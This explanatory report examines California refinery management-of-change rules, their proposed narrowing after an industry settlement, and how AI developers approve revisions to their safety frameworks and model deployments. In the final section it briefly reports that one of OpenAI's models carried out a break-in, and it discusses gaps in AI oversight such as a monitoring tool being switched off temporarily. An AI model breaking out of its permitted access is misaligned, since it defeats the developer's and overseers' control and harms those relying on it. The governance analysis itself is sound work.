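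- isolate the leaking equipment
- shut down and depressurise the process
- define conditions for handling the leak that are at least as safe as shutting down or isolating the process.

This requirement would probably have done more to protect the 19 workers at Richmond than any review of the repair. Chevron could have kept the unit running only if it had defined conditions under which running it was as safe as shutting it down.

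### A major change, worked through

A change is major under the 2017 rule if it does any of the following:

- introduces a new process, new process equipment or a new highly hazardous material
- takes operations outside the established safe operating limits
- creates a new process safety hazard or makes an existing one worse.

A process safety hazard is one that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm.

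A major change requires two extra analyses. In a damage mechanism review, a team asks how the equipment could fail, for example through corrosion, cracking or repeated stress. The team must have expertise in engineering, inspection, failure mechanisms and operations. It checks whether the metal suits its use and looks for operating conditions that could speed up the damage. It also considers the equipment's inspection history and the industry's experience with similar processes. If the refinery already has a damage mechanism review for the process, it can re-examine that one instead of doing a new one, but it must do this before approving the change.

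In a hierarchy of hazard controls analysis, another team first asks whether the refinery can remove a hazard, and only then considers adding safeguards. This team must include an operator who currently works on the process. It must also review public information on what other refineries have done and what government agencies have recommended.

Suppose a refinery wants to buy cheaper crude that will raise the sulphur content in one pipe from 1% to 1.5%. The documented limit is 2%, and the refinery will use its existing equipment. The pipe wall is 5 mm thick and must stay at least 3 mm thick to be safe. The present crude removes 0.25 mm a year, and the new crude would remove 0.4 mm. These figures are invented, but they show how a change within the limits can be major. The time left before the wall becomes too thin would be:

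With the present crude: (5 − 3) ÷ 0.25 = 8 years

With the new crude: (5 − 3) ÷ 0.4 = 5 years

If the pipe wall is next due to be measured in six years, the pipe would stay safe for two years beyond that date with the present crude, but would become unsafe a year before it with the new crude. The change is major because it makes an existing hazard worse.

The damage mechanism review should reveal the faster corrosion. The reviewers should also ask where the inspector took the 5 mm measurement, because a length of steel with less silicon could be thinner than that spot. The hazard controls team would then consider its options in the order the rule sets.

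| Control, from most to least preferred | Option for this pipe |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Probably none, since the unit exists to process hot, flammable oil |
| Reduce the hazard without add-on devices | Keep the present crude, or fit a pipe made of more resistant steel |
| Passive safeguard | Put a barrier between the pipe and the places where people work |
| Active safeguard | Install gas detectors that automatically close valves |
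| Procedural safeguard | Measure the pipe wall every two years |

The rule requires the team to recommend reducing the hazard as far as feasible before it turns to safeguards, so the team would have to deal with the choice of crude and steel first. Managers might prefer to approve the crude and measure the wall more often, since that is likely to be cheap and wouldn't require a shutdown, but the rule ranks that option last. The team could still recommend more frequent measurements in addition to reducing the hazard.

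### Identical repairs

Even the 2017 rule would not have required a change review for every repair to the Richmond pipe. If Chevron had replaced the thin pipe with a new one made to the same specification, this would have counted as a replacement in kind rather than a change, although the new pipe would have corroded in the same way. The same problem arose at Texas City, where Amoco replaced a blowdown drum with an identical one.

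In January 2014 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended that every MOC review, process hazard analysis and significant process repair prompt an analysis of inherently safer options. California required the analysis only for major changes, the design of new processes, and recommendations from certain hazard analyses and major incident investigations.

The rule partly makes up for this by requiring refineries to revalidate their damage mechanism reviews and hazard controls analyses at least every five years, even if nothing changes. For an ageing pipe, this may be more useful than a better change procedure, because reviewers would examine the pipe without waiting for someone to propose a modification. But the pipe might wear out between reviews, so the refinery still needs regular inspections.

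### What managers can do with a recommendation

Chevron could also disregard good advice at Richmond. The 2017 rule lets managers reject a recommendation from the damage or hazard controls team only if they show in writing that it rests on material factual errors, is irrelevant to process safety, or is infeasible. Cost alone does not make a recommendation infeasible. Managers may also substitute a measure that works at least as well. They must give team members a chance to comment and must record their comments.

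Cost can still affect the decision, because the rule's definition of "feasible" includes economic factors along with safety, legal and technical ones. A manager who wanted to avoid buying new pipe could cite the cost along with the difficulty of getting materials or the need for a long shutdown. The written explanation would make a weak excuse easier for an inspector to find, but the decision could take effect without anyone outside the refinery agreeing with that explanation.

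The rule also generally gives refineries 30 months from the analysis to complete work that does not require a shutdown, and until the next scheduled maintenance shutdown to complete other work. A refinery can take longer if it shows in writing that the deadline is infeasible. It must correct process safety hazards promptly, with interim safeguards if the permanent repair has to wait. Managers must put any delay to a completion date through MOC. At Geismar, Williams took more than three years to mark a recommendation complete, and the work was still wrong. California's deadlines could have exposed the delay, but someone would still have needed to check the equipment to find the error.

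A new process cannot start until the refinery has implemented or resolved the recommendations from these analyses. For a major change to an existing process, the rule clearly requires the analysis before the change, but it is less explicit about whether the refinery must also finish the recommended work first. A manager might argue that the refinery can start processing the new crude now and install the better pipe at the next shutdown. The refinery would then have to show that its interim safeguards were good enough.

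### Staff cuts and extra duties

California requires a separate assessment before a refinery makes any of these organisational changes:

- reducing staffing levels
- reducing employees' classification levels
- changing the length of shifts
- increasing employees' responsibilities by 15% or more.

The duty applies if the change will last more than 90 calendar days and affects operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. It also covers contractors' employees in permanent positions.

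Before the assessment, the refinery must update the job descriptions of everyone the change might affect. A team then examines the change and reports its findings in writing. It must consider factors such as fatigue, workload, experience and the time needed to complete each task. The refinery must also tell the affected employees about the change before making it.

California requires an assessment for a lasting cut in operating staff, whatever the manager thinks its effect will be. This rule is much easier to apply than OSHA's memorandum, under which a manager must first decide whether the cut could affect the process.

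The 15% threshold is harder to apply because the rule doesn't say whether to count equipment, tasks or hours. If an operator looks after 20 pumps, adding three increases the number by 15% and adding two increases it by only 10%, but two unreliable pumps could take more work than three good ones. A refinery could choose the measure that keeps an increase below the threshold.

The refinery manager, or someone the manager designates, must certify, based on "reasonable inquiry", that the assessment is accurate and that the change meets the requirements. This makes it harder for a senior manager to claim ignorance of a staffing cut, but it does not guarantee that the smaller crew can run the plant safely. The firm certifies its own change and does not need the regulator's agreement.

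The 90-day condition could exempt a dangerous vacancy from assessment. At Flixborough, the works engineer's post had been empty for less than 90 days when managers approved the bypass. A similar firm in California would need to assess the vacancy only if it expected the post to stay empty for more than 90 days and treated the vacancy as a reduction in staffing. A manager who hoped to fill the post within two months could reasonably conclude that the duty did not apply.

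### What workers can do

The refinery must provide for "effective participation" in change reviews by affected operating and maintenance employees and their representatives. They also take part in damage reviews, hazard controls analyses and organisational assessments. If the workers have a union, it may choose who joins the teams. Workers and their representatives can also see the documents used in the reviews, including trade secrets, although the refinery may require a confidentiality agreement.

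An operator on the team may know things that the drawings don't show, such as that a valve leaks or that a reboiler stands idle for months. The five managers who approved the Torrance variance had no operator among them. But the rule does not give workers a vote or a veto, so managers can still approve a change that workers disagree with.

Workers have stronger powers in an emergency. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge shut down a unit because of a process safety hazard, and that operator has the authority to do so. California gave most workers less power than the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended, which was to let them stop unsafe work until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator stepped in.

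Employees can also report hazards anonymously. The refinery must answer a written report in writing within 30 days and promptly correct hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone. Anonymity could help a junior worker who notices a bad modification but doesn't want to challenge a manager. It is less useful in a small crew, where only one or two people may know about the problem.

### Early citations and the regulator's role

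Refiners and unions soon disagreed about what participation meant. *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management*, by the United Steelworkers union, describes the first citations, issued about ten months after the rule took effect. A Houston lawyer argued that refineries only had to let workers review and comment on proposals, while the union said workers must help develop the plans. The rule's wording supports the union's reading better, because it requires participation "throughout all phases" of the work, but it does not oblige managers to accept what workers say.

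The state sought more than $100,000 in penalties from four refineries. Chevron's Richmond refinery faced a $370 penalty for allegedly withholding documents, keeping a worker out of planning meetings, and preventing workers chosen by the union from joining safety teams. Tesoro's Martinez refinery faced $1,270, also over access to documents. Kern Oil faced $81,270 after two inspections.

Chevron's El Segundo refinery faced $57,470 in penalties in a case that resembled a poor change review. The state alleged that the company evaluated a temporary pump without ensuring that experienced operators, maintenance workers and engineers took part, and that the evaluation broke other process safety requirements. The companies appealed some of the citations, and a Chevron spokesman said some of the requirements were complex and unclear. The citations show that inspectors used the new rule, but not whether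 most refineries were reviewing changes better than before.

Cal/OSHA still does not approve individual changes. A refinery must give the agency any document it prepares under the rule, but only on request. Inspectors could therefore read the analysis of a major change before the refinery made the change, if they knew about it and had time to ask.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended that competent regulatory staff review every refinery's process hazard analysis and inspect regularly to see that the refinery followed it. California required neither, but in July 2021 the board closed its recommendation as an "acceptable alternative", calling the new rule much more robust and pointing out that Cal/OSHA already had the power to inspect and ask for documents. This judgement was generous, because the board's investigation of the Richmond fire had found that Cal/OSHA lacked the money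 for a well-staffed team capable of thorough inspections, and the power to inspect did not provide that money.

### The refinery that left the rule

The 2017 rule defines a petroleum refinery by its industry code, and renewable fuel plants have a different code. Marathon's plant at Martinez was a petroleum refinery for more than a century, until 2020, and began making fuel from fats, oils and greases in early 2023. The conversion, a very large change, therefore moved the plant out of the stricter rule and back under the older state standard, according to California's *Proposed Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2024).

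In November 2023 the plant had two fires in the same unit within eight days. The first followed a physical change, in which workers fitted a blind flange (a solid cover for the end of a pipe) because the unit's configuration had changed. About two weeks later, hot renewable diesel leaked from the flange and caught fire. Marathon's investigation identified four root causes. Three were in the equipment's design, and Marathon linked one of those to the hazard analysis process.

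In the second fire, as at Richmond, someone was close to failing equipment while the unit was still running. Managers sent an operator, Jerome Serrano, to turn off burners on an overheating furnace, and a tube burst and severely burned him. KQED's *Marathon's Martinez Refinery Hit With State Fines Over Fire That Burned Worker* reports that Cal/OSHA cited Marathon for nine alleged violations, including failing to remove employees from imminent danger.

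Cal/OSHA supported the union's request to extend the 2017 rule to renewable refineries, because the hazards were nearly identical. But staff at the state's standards board pointed out that nobody knew whether Marathon would have complied with the stricter requirements. In July 2026 the state was still developing rules for the sector, according to Biofuels Digest's *Marathon renewable refinery workers cite safety concerns during labor dispute* (2026).

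By then Marathon had locked out its unionised workers, who had gone on strike over terms that they said led to understaffing and excessive overtime. *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* (Gross, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state fined the company for not properly training all the replacement workers, exposing them to potentially deadly hazards. The state's citations are about training, so they are not evidence that Marathon failed to review a change.

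Replacing a crew is an organisational change in the ordinary sense, but even the 2017 rule might not require an assessment of it. If the new crew matched the old one in number, classifications, shifts and duties, none of the listed triggers would clearly apply. The refinery would still have to train the new workers before they worked on the process, but it would not have to assess the loss of the old crew's experience.

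## Who decides which refinery changes are major?

A California refinery decides whether a change is major, but it has to apply the state's definition. The oil industry has been trying to narrow that definition since 2019. A major change requires two extra analyses, the damage mechanism review and the hierarchy of hazard controls analysis, so a narrower definition would mean fewer of both. In 2024 state agencies agreed to propose a narrower definition. The state's workplace safety board reportedly rejected it in September 2026, but by then the environmental agency had put a nearly identical definition into its own refinery rules.

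### Two lawsuits and a private settlement

The Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA), the state's main oil lobby, filed two lawsuits on 9 July 2019, less than two years after the refinery rule took effect. It argued in state court that parts of the rule were unclear, unnecessary and inconsistent with the laws that authorized them. It argued in federal court that the provisions on worker representatives conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law on unions and collective bargaining. Both lawsuits also challenged the state's accidental-release rules, which protect the public as well as workers and use many of the same terms. The United Steelworkers union joined both cases to defend the rules.

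WSPA settled in September 2024, before either court had decided the dispute. It signed the *Settlement Agreement* (2024) with three state bodies: Cal/OSHA, which enforces the refinery rule; the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which adopts it; and the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA), which is responsible for the accidental-release rules. Cal/OSHA had to propose amendments in the agreement's exact wording and argue for that wording at an advisory meeting. Any change to the wording before it went to the Standards Board needed the agreement of both Cal/OSHA and WSPA. The Standards Board promised to vote on the amendments, but it did not promise to approve them.

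WSPA dropped its lawsuits but can sue again if, within three years, the state does not adopt the agreed wording or other wording that WSPA accepts.

The Steelworkers union did not sign the settlement. Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries* reports that the union heard about possible talks and asked several times to take part, but got no answer. WSPA told the union about the settlement after negotiating it, and the union's lawyers refused to approve it. The union had good reason to object, because much of the agreement concerned how workers take part in safety reviews. By the time workers could comment, Cal/OSHA had already committed to defending the text.

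### The old and proposed definitions

The Standards Board opened the amendments to public comment on 28 November 2025 and held a hearing on 15 January 2026. The table compares the 2017 definition with the one in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text*.

| Type of change | 2017 definition | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| New process | Major | Major |
| New process equipment | Major | Major only if it takes operation outside safe operating limits |
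| New highly hazardous material | Major | Major only if it takes operation outside safe operating limits |
| Alteration that creates or worsens a process safety hazard | Major | Major only if it takes operation outside safe operating limits |
| Operation outside safe operating limits | Major | Major if it results from new equipment, a new material or an alteration |
| Replacement in kind | Exempt from change review | Expressly not an alteration |

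The proposal would remove many changes from the 2017 definition of a major change and add none. For example, the switch to higher-sulphur crude described earlier would no longer be major, because the sulphur would stay within the documented limit.

The refinery also sets its own safe operating limits. If it set them wide, fewer changes would push operations outside them, and the proposal would require fewer extra analyses.

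### Removing a safeguard

Safe operating limits describe only the conditions inside the equipment, so a refinery can remove a device that protects people when something goes wrong and still be within every limit.

Take a vessel with an alarm that sounds when the liquid gets too high and an automatic trip that stops the feed if the level keeps rising. The trip has shut the unit down by mistake several times, so managers want to remove it and rely on an operator to respond to the alarm. With invented figures, the level control fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the expected number of overflows a year is:

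With the trip: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years

Without the trip: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in 100 years

Removing the trip makes an overflow 100 times as likely. The refinery still plans to run the vessel at the same temperature, pressure, flow and level, with the same liquid. The change is major under the 2017 definition because it worsens an existing hazard, but it would not be major under the proposal.

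Cal/OSHA might argue that removing the trip "results in" operation outside the limits, because an overflow would exceed the level limit. That would stretch the wording considerably. Nearly any alteration that worsens a hazard makes the process more likely to exceed some limit, so on this reading the amendment would have changed very little.

Managers would still need an ordinary MOC review before removing the trip, and a good reviewer might well refuse. But they would not have to carry out the hierarchy of hazard controls analysis. The hierarchy ranks procedural safeguards, such as an operator's response, below active ones, such as an automatic trip. The analysis team would also include an operator from the process, who might know how often people miss the alarm. Under the proposal, a team might not look at the choice until the next five-yearly update of the analysis.

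The valves at Williams's Geismar plant are a real example of the same problem, although the plant was in Louisiana and so outside California's rule. The 2017 definition would have made the valves a major change because they were new equipment. But they were installed to let one reboiler stand idle while the column kept running, presumably under much the same conditions as before, so the proposal would probably have let the company skip the extra analyses, even though the valves cut the reboilers off from their only relief valve.

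### What would count as worker participation

The 2017 rule requires "effective participation" by workers in all phases of a change review, but does not define the term. Under the proposal, a refinery would meet this requirement if it gave advance notice of the review and considered what the participants said. It would not have to postpone a review if the union failed to choose a representative or the representative did not attend.

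This would have largely settled the dispute over participation in the industry's favour, a dispute that began with the first citations under the rule. The proposal also stated that employers need not accept workers' recommendations, but this would have changed little because workers have no veto under the 2017 rule either.

The proposal would also have removed the union's right to choose which employees join safety teams. Instead, the refinery's written participation plan would set out how to select them. The refinery must consult employees and their representatives on this plan but does not need their agreement. A union could still select an "employee representative", but only from employees on the site, so it could no longer send an official from its national office.

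The amendments did not specify how much notice a refinery must give of a meeting. The Los Angeles City Fire Department raised the same issue with the matching accidental-release amendments, and CalEPA replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that refineries needed flexibility because circumstances vary. A refinery could therefore announce a meeting the afternoon before, and go ahead without the operators if none of them could leave the control room.

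The 2017 wording does not guarantee good participation either. Contra Costa Health told CalEPA that its inspections had found some refineries pushing employee representatives to attend meetings instead of releasing the people who operate or maintain the plant from their work to attend.

Workers would have kept their rights to refuse dangerous tasks, recommend a shutdown and report hazards anonymously.

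### Did the amendments only clarify the rule?

WSPA reasonably complained that the 2017 definition was vague, was too broad and covered "even trivial changes", according to the summary in the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. Read literally, the rule makes all new process equipment a major change, whatever its size. A refinery that added one pressure gauge to a pipe might need two teams of specialists to analyse the change. The definition also sets no minimum for how much worse an alteration must make a hazard, so reviewers could keep disagreeing about very small effects.

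The proposed test is much easier to apply. An engineer can compare a planned temperature with a documented limit in a minute, and an inspector can check the answer later. CalEPA defended the same test as "more quantifiable and enforceable". But the state could have dealt with trivial changes more narrowly, by exempting certain minor equipment or by requiring a significant increase in the hazard. The word "significant" would leave room for argument, as it does in the British offshore test for a material change, but removing the trip would clearly have met that requirement.

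The industry argued from labour law that the state had given unions specific rights they should have to win through collective bargaining. The proposed participation plan was meant to answer this objection. The parties settled, so it is still unclear whether a federal court would have accepted the argument.

The Standards Board's claim that the amendments "only clarify" existing requirements is hard to accept. In its statement of reasons, the Board described the new test as an addition to the definition and did not mention that the clause on worsening a hazard would be removed. It estimated that the amendments would cost the 11 refineries about $21,000 in total, with each refinery spending 22 hours of staff time to update procedures and training materials. It did not estimate how many analyses refineries would no longer have to do.

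The Standards Board was also inconsistent about the hazard controls team's duty to review what other refineries have done and what government agencies have recommended. It wrote in its *Notice of Proposed Action* that the amendments would change this duty "from mandatory to permissive", but claimed in its statement of reasons that they would not reduce the scope of the research. One amendment did make the rule stricter by requiring the team to explain in writing why it had not recommended a measure it had considered.

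The Standards Board's better argument was that it could lose in court if it left the rule alone. WSPA could sue again, and a judge might strike down some of the protections. A refinery cited for breaking the rule could also use WSPA's arguments in its defence. A weaker rule that survives may protect workers better than a strong one that a court throws out. But the Standards Board did not estimate how likely it was to lose, so it is hard to judge whether the concessions were worth making.

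### What the opponents said

The BlueGreen Alliance (2025), a coalition of unions and environmental groups, objected to the narrower definition of a major change, the weaker preference for eliminating hazards, and the loss of power for workers and their unions. It pointed out that the state had "painstakingly negotiated" the original protections with WSPA after the Richmond fire.

Its remaining objection was that the amendments would have excluded highly hazardous materials in amounts below certain thresholds, while the 2017 rule covers them in any amount. Charlotte Brody, a vice president of the alliance, told the state that refinery workers had seen people use thresholds to ignore real dangers, according to Inside Climate News.

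For a gas, the threshold would typically be 200 cubic feet, which Contra Costa Health converts to 18 pounds of hydrogen sulphide. This gas can kill within minutes at about one part in 1,000, so 200 cubic feet would contaminate 200,000 cubic feet of air to that level, more than the volume of two Olympic swimming pools. CalEPA answered that smaller amounts would still count as part of a process if they were connected to it, or close enough to be involved in the same accident. That leaves a much smaller gap, mainly for stand-alone containers.

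The Los Angeles City Fire Department, which had no stake in the bargaining between refiners and unions, also thought the new definition could let refineries avoid essential safety reviews. CalEPA disagreed and said the department had not explained how this would happen. The department's comment did give little detail, but removing an automatic trip is one change that could escape these reviews.

### Two agencies, two outcomes

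Gruenberg reports that the Standards Board voted unanimously on 18 September 2026 to reject the amendments, so the 2017 definition and the union's right to choose team members remain in force. He does not give the members' reasons. His article, in the labour news outlet People's World, overstates the proposal by claiming that it would have barred workers from safety reviews. But he quotes officials from the Steelworkers and the BlueGreen Alliance welcoming the vote, and they are unlikely to be wrong about the result. In July the California Department of Industrial Relations' rulemaking page listed no step after the January hearing, which is consistent with a September vote but does not confirm it. The Standards Board's minutes would be better evidence.

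By contrast, CalEPA had already amended its accidental-release rules. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the amendments on 10 April, with effect from 1 July (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2026). They are part of the same settlement. They change the sections that the Standards Board's notice had listed as CalEPA's part of it, and they closely follow the wording agreed with WSPA. After public comments, CalEPA corrected the new definition of a major change so that it applied only to refineries. The first draft would have covered other industries too.

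A refinery must therefore work with two definitions of a major change. Removing the trip is major under the workplace safety rule but not under the accidental-release rules. The refinery must comply with both, so it still has to do the extra analyses. But local agencies such as Contra Costa Health, which inspect refineries under the accidental-release rules, have less basis for demanding them. Enforcement will depend more on Cal/OSHA, which has struggled to staff its refinery unit. Garrett Brown, a former Cal/OSHA official, told Public Health Watch that seven of the unit's ten posts were vacant in November 2024. The state said that only three were vacant in April 2025.

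If the Standards Board rejected the amendments, WSPA can go back to court. The settlement pauses any legal deadline from July 2019 until about September 2028, so WSPA does not need to hurry.

Supporters of the 2017 rule have also tried to put some of it into statute, where the Standards Board could not remove it. Senate Bill 966, written by state senator Lena Gonzalez and sponsored by the regional Steelworkers, would protect workers' rights to refuse dangerous work, take part in safety reviews, choose their own representatives and report hazards anonymously. Nick Plurkowski, a local union leader, told CalMatters that the union wanted the bill partly because of "how quickly CalEPA folded".

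WSPA opposed the bill because it would override the settlement, and its lobbyist Zach Leary complained of "regulatory and legislative whiplash". The governor's Department of Finance also opposed it, citing unbudgeted costs and the risk of more litigation. The bill cleared a key fiscal committee in mid-August 2026, but the department's opposition meant the governor might not sign it. The protections that CalMatters lists do not include the definition of a major change. Even if the bill passed, a later Standards Board might still be able to narrow that definition, leaving workers guaranteed a place in fewer of the extra analyses.

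## How do AI developers approve changes to their safety rules and systems?

California's refiners sued the state and then negotiated with it to try to narrow the definition of a major change. An AI developer writes the equivalent definition itself, in its safety framework. This is a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one.

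A developer can revise its safety framework, for example by raising the capability level at which a model must have stronger protection against theft. It can also change the systems the framework governs, by training a model further, changing the network settings of a test environment, or letting a model use employees' email. At a chemical plant, revising the framework would be like rewriting the safe operating limits, and changing a system would be like fitting a bigger pump. Both kinds of change need control, because a rule against exceeding limits does little to constrain a firm that can easily rewrite them.

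### Who approves a revision to the framework

At Anthropic, the board of directors approves changes to the safety rules. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees whom Anthropic has tried to keep free of any financial interest in the company. The trust cannot veto a change, but the board has reason to listen to it because it has the power to elect directors.

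OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out capability levels and the safeguards that each requires. In May, OpenAI (2026) added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. This newer framework has a section on "Framework change management", a term very close to the chemical industry's "management of change". Several senior officials, including the general counsel and the heads of safety and security teams, may propose an update. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the company needs. OpenAI then presents material updates "for oversight" to a safety committee of its parent foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The section does not name the person or body that gives final approval.

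| Question | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a revision? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, named senior officials or executive leadership |
| Who approves it? | Board of directors | Not specified |
| Who else has a role? | The trust, which the board consults | A board committee and the Irish board, which oversee material updates |
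| When must the firm publish it? | On or before the day it takes effect | Within 30 days of a material update |
| Must it give reasons? | It must record the differences, and usually explains them | Yes, for material updates |
| Must an outsider agree? | No | No |

Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover results, so the reviewer could confirm that the board had voted on a revision without having to ask whether the new rule was weaker than the old one. OpenAI conducts its own assessment of its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months.

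Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes quickly, and most of these revisions were small, but a small revision can still remove a protection. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard for more dangerous models. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. The amendment extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This may be right, but the company began applying the standard that same month. An outside reviewer would probably have asked whether Anthropic narrowed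 the standard because of this analysis or because it could not otherwise comply.

In an earlier and clearer case, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates where it fell short in the policy's first year. It completed one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing plausibly that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It had also replaced some of the test tasks specified in the policy without revising the policy itself, although one reading of the text required a revision. Anthropic believed the new tasks were better, just as the maintenance department at the plant with the leaking gasket had believed its new material was better.

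### The revision that dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced the whole previous policy. Until then, the company had promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards. Each capability threshold required a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level. But under version 2.2, if a model needed the next level before those protections were ready, Anthropic could use other measures to keep the risk acceptable in the meantime.

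Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard regardless of what its competitors do. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

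Anthropic still commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

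Neither commitment applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, and it is the main reason for the rewrite. Version 3.1 clarified that the company can still pause in other situations, and the current version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Its managers would therefore decide at the time, when a pause would hurt the company most.

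In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- The thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished.
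- Governments had acted slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but the company rejected that option because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy. According to Slashdot, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

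The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved the new version unanimously. Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed an early draft, although the procedure does not require outside comment before approval. Semafor reports that a board member defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Futurism accused Anthropic of dropping its core safety commitment and suggested that it was abandoning its founding principles, as its rivals had. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the roadmap and risk reports but points out that they still depend largely on the company's own reporting. It also worries that other firms will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it would rather Anthropic be honest about its constraints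 than make a promise it would not keep.

The revision followed the required steps as far as the public record shows, and Anthropic explained it at length. A refinery that raised a safe operating limit would have to consider whether its equipment could withstand the new conditions. Without claiming that its models needed less protection than before, Anthropic argued that pausing alone might leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. A refinery can't make this argument, since shutting a dangerous unit protects its neighbours whatever other refineries do. The argument could be correct for AI, but it depends on forecasting how competitors and governments would behave, and the people who approved the revision were responsible for a company that would lose business by pausing.

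When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided safety experts, several of whom praised OpenAI for publishing the revision voluntarily.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links this to a break-in by one of the company's models and to the growing hacking ability of another, called Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. Anthropic had revised its rules before reaching the highest levels, partly to avoid this position. A firm that rewrites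 a threshold as its model crosses it may have learned something new about the danger, but it also has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

### Who approves a change to a model or its access

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. The officer and the chief executive also approve each risk report and decide whether its assessment is good enough to support the company's plans. They then send the report to the board and the trust. The company needs the trust's approval only if it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models create much of the same risk anyway. The board must also approve the report in that case.

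An outsider must review the report only if it covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the overall assessment. The trust may also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company cannot stop them from publishing criticism that does not reveal confidential information. In February Anthropic wrote that its models did not yet require such a review, but that it was running trials.

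The timing of Anthropic's outside review is a weakness. The company sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. The company is working towards completing outside reviews before the board and trust see the report, and may require this later. At Geismar, a review that began after the work had finished was awkward to act on. It would be similarly awkward to withdraw a model that thousands of customers already use.

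Anthropic's policy is also looser on temporary changes than the chemical industry's guidance, which calls for the same review as for permanent changes, plus an end date. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a risk report, it must keep to that description or record noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report. It should try hard to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase the risk, but the policy expressly distinguishes these from temporary ones. If an engineer at Anthropic switched off a monitoring tool for a week, the public might learn about it only months later. The policy sets no time limit on temporary changes, though the company may well have stricter internal rules.

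OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has introduced safety cases into this process, borrowing the name of the document that offshore operators must submit, but it does not need a regulator to accept them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, may review the decisions, and the foundation's board committee may oversee them. As OpenAI described the group's role in 2025, the group could recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership made the final decision.

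A checkpoint resembles a pre-startup safety review more than MOC. It covers the move from research to everyday use, but people can make many changes within a single stage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly addresses this. For models under EU law, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks if it has reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting them. Its examples include further training that makes the model more capable, and new connections to OpenAI's systems that increase the risk.

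This test closely resembles the British offshore definition of a material change, which also depends on whether the basis for accepting the risk still holds. On an offshore platform, the regulator accepted the risk and must accept it again before a material change takes effect. At OpenAI, the company itself accepted the risk, decides whether the basis still holds, and carries out the new assessment.

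OpenAI's process requires the company to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which this justification might fail. A list of those conditions would have helped at Torrance, where managers reused the 2012 variance without one. However, a list only helps if someone checks it against the system before each change.

Google DeepMind has also kept these decisions within the company. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, since revised, allowed a model that reached a critical capability level to go into general use only after a corporate governance body judged the model's safety case adequate.

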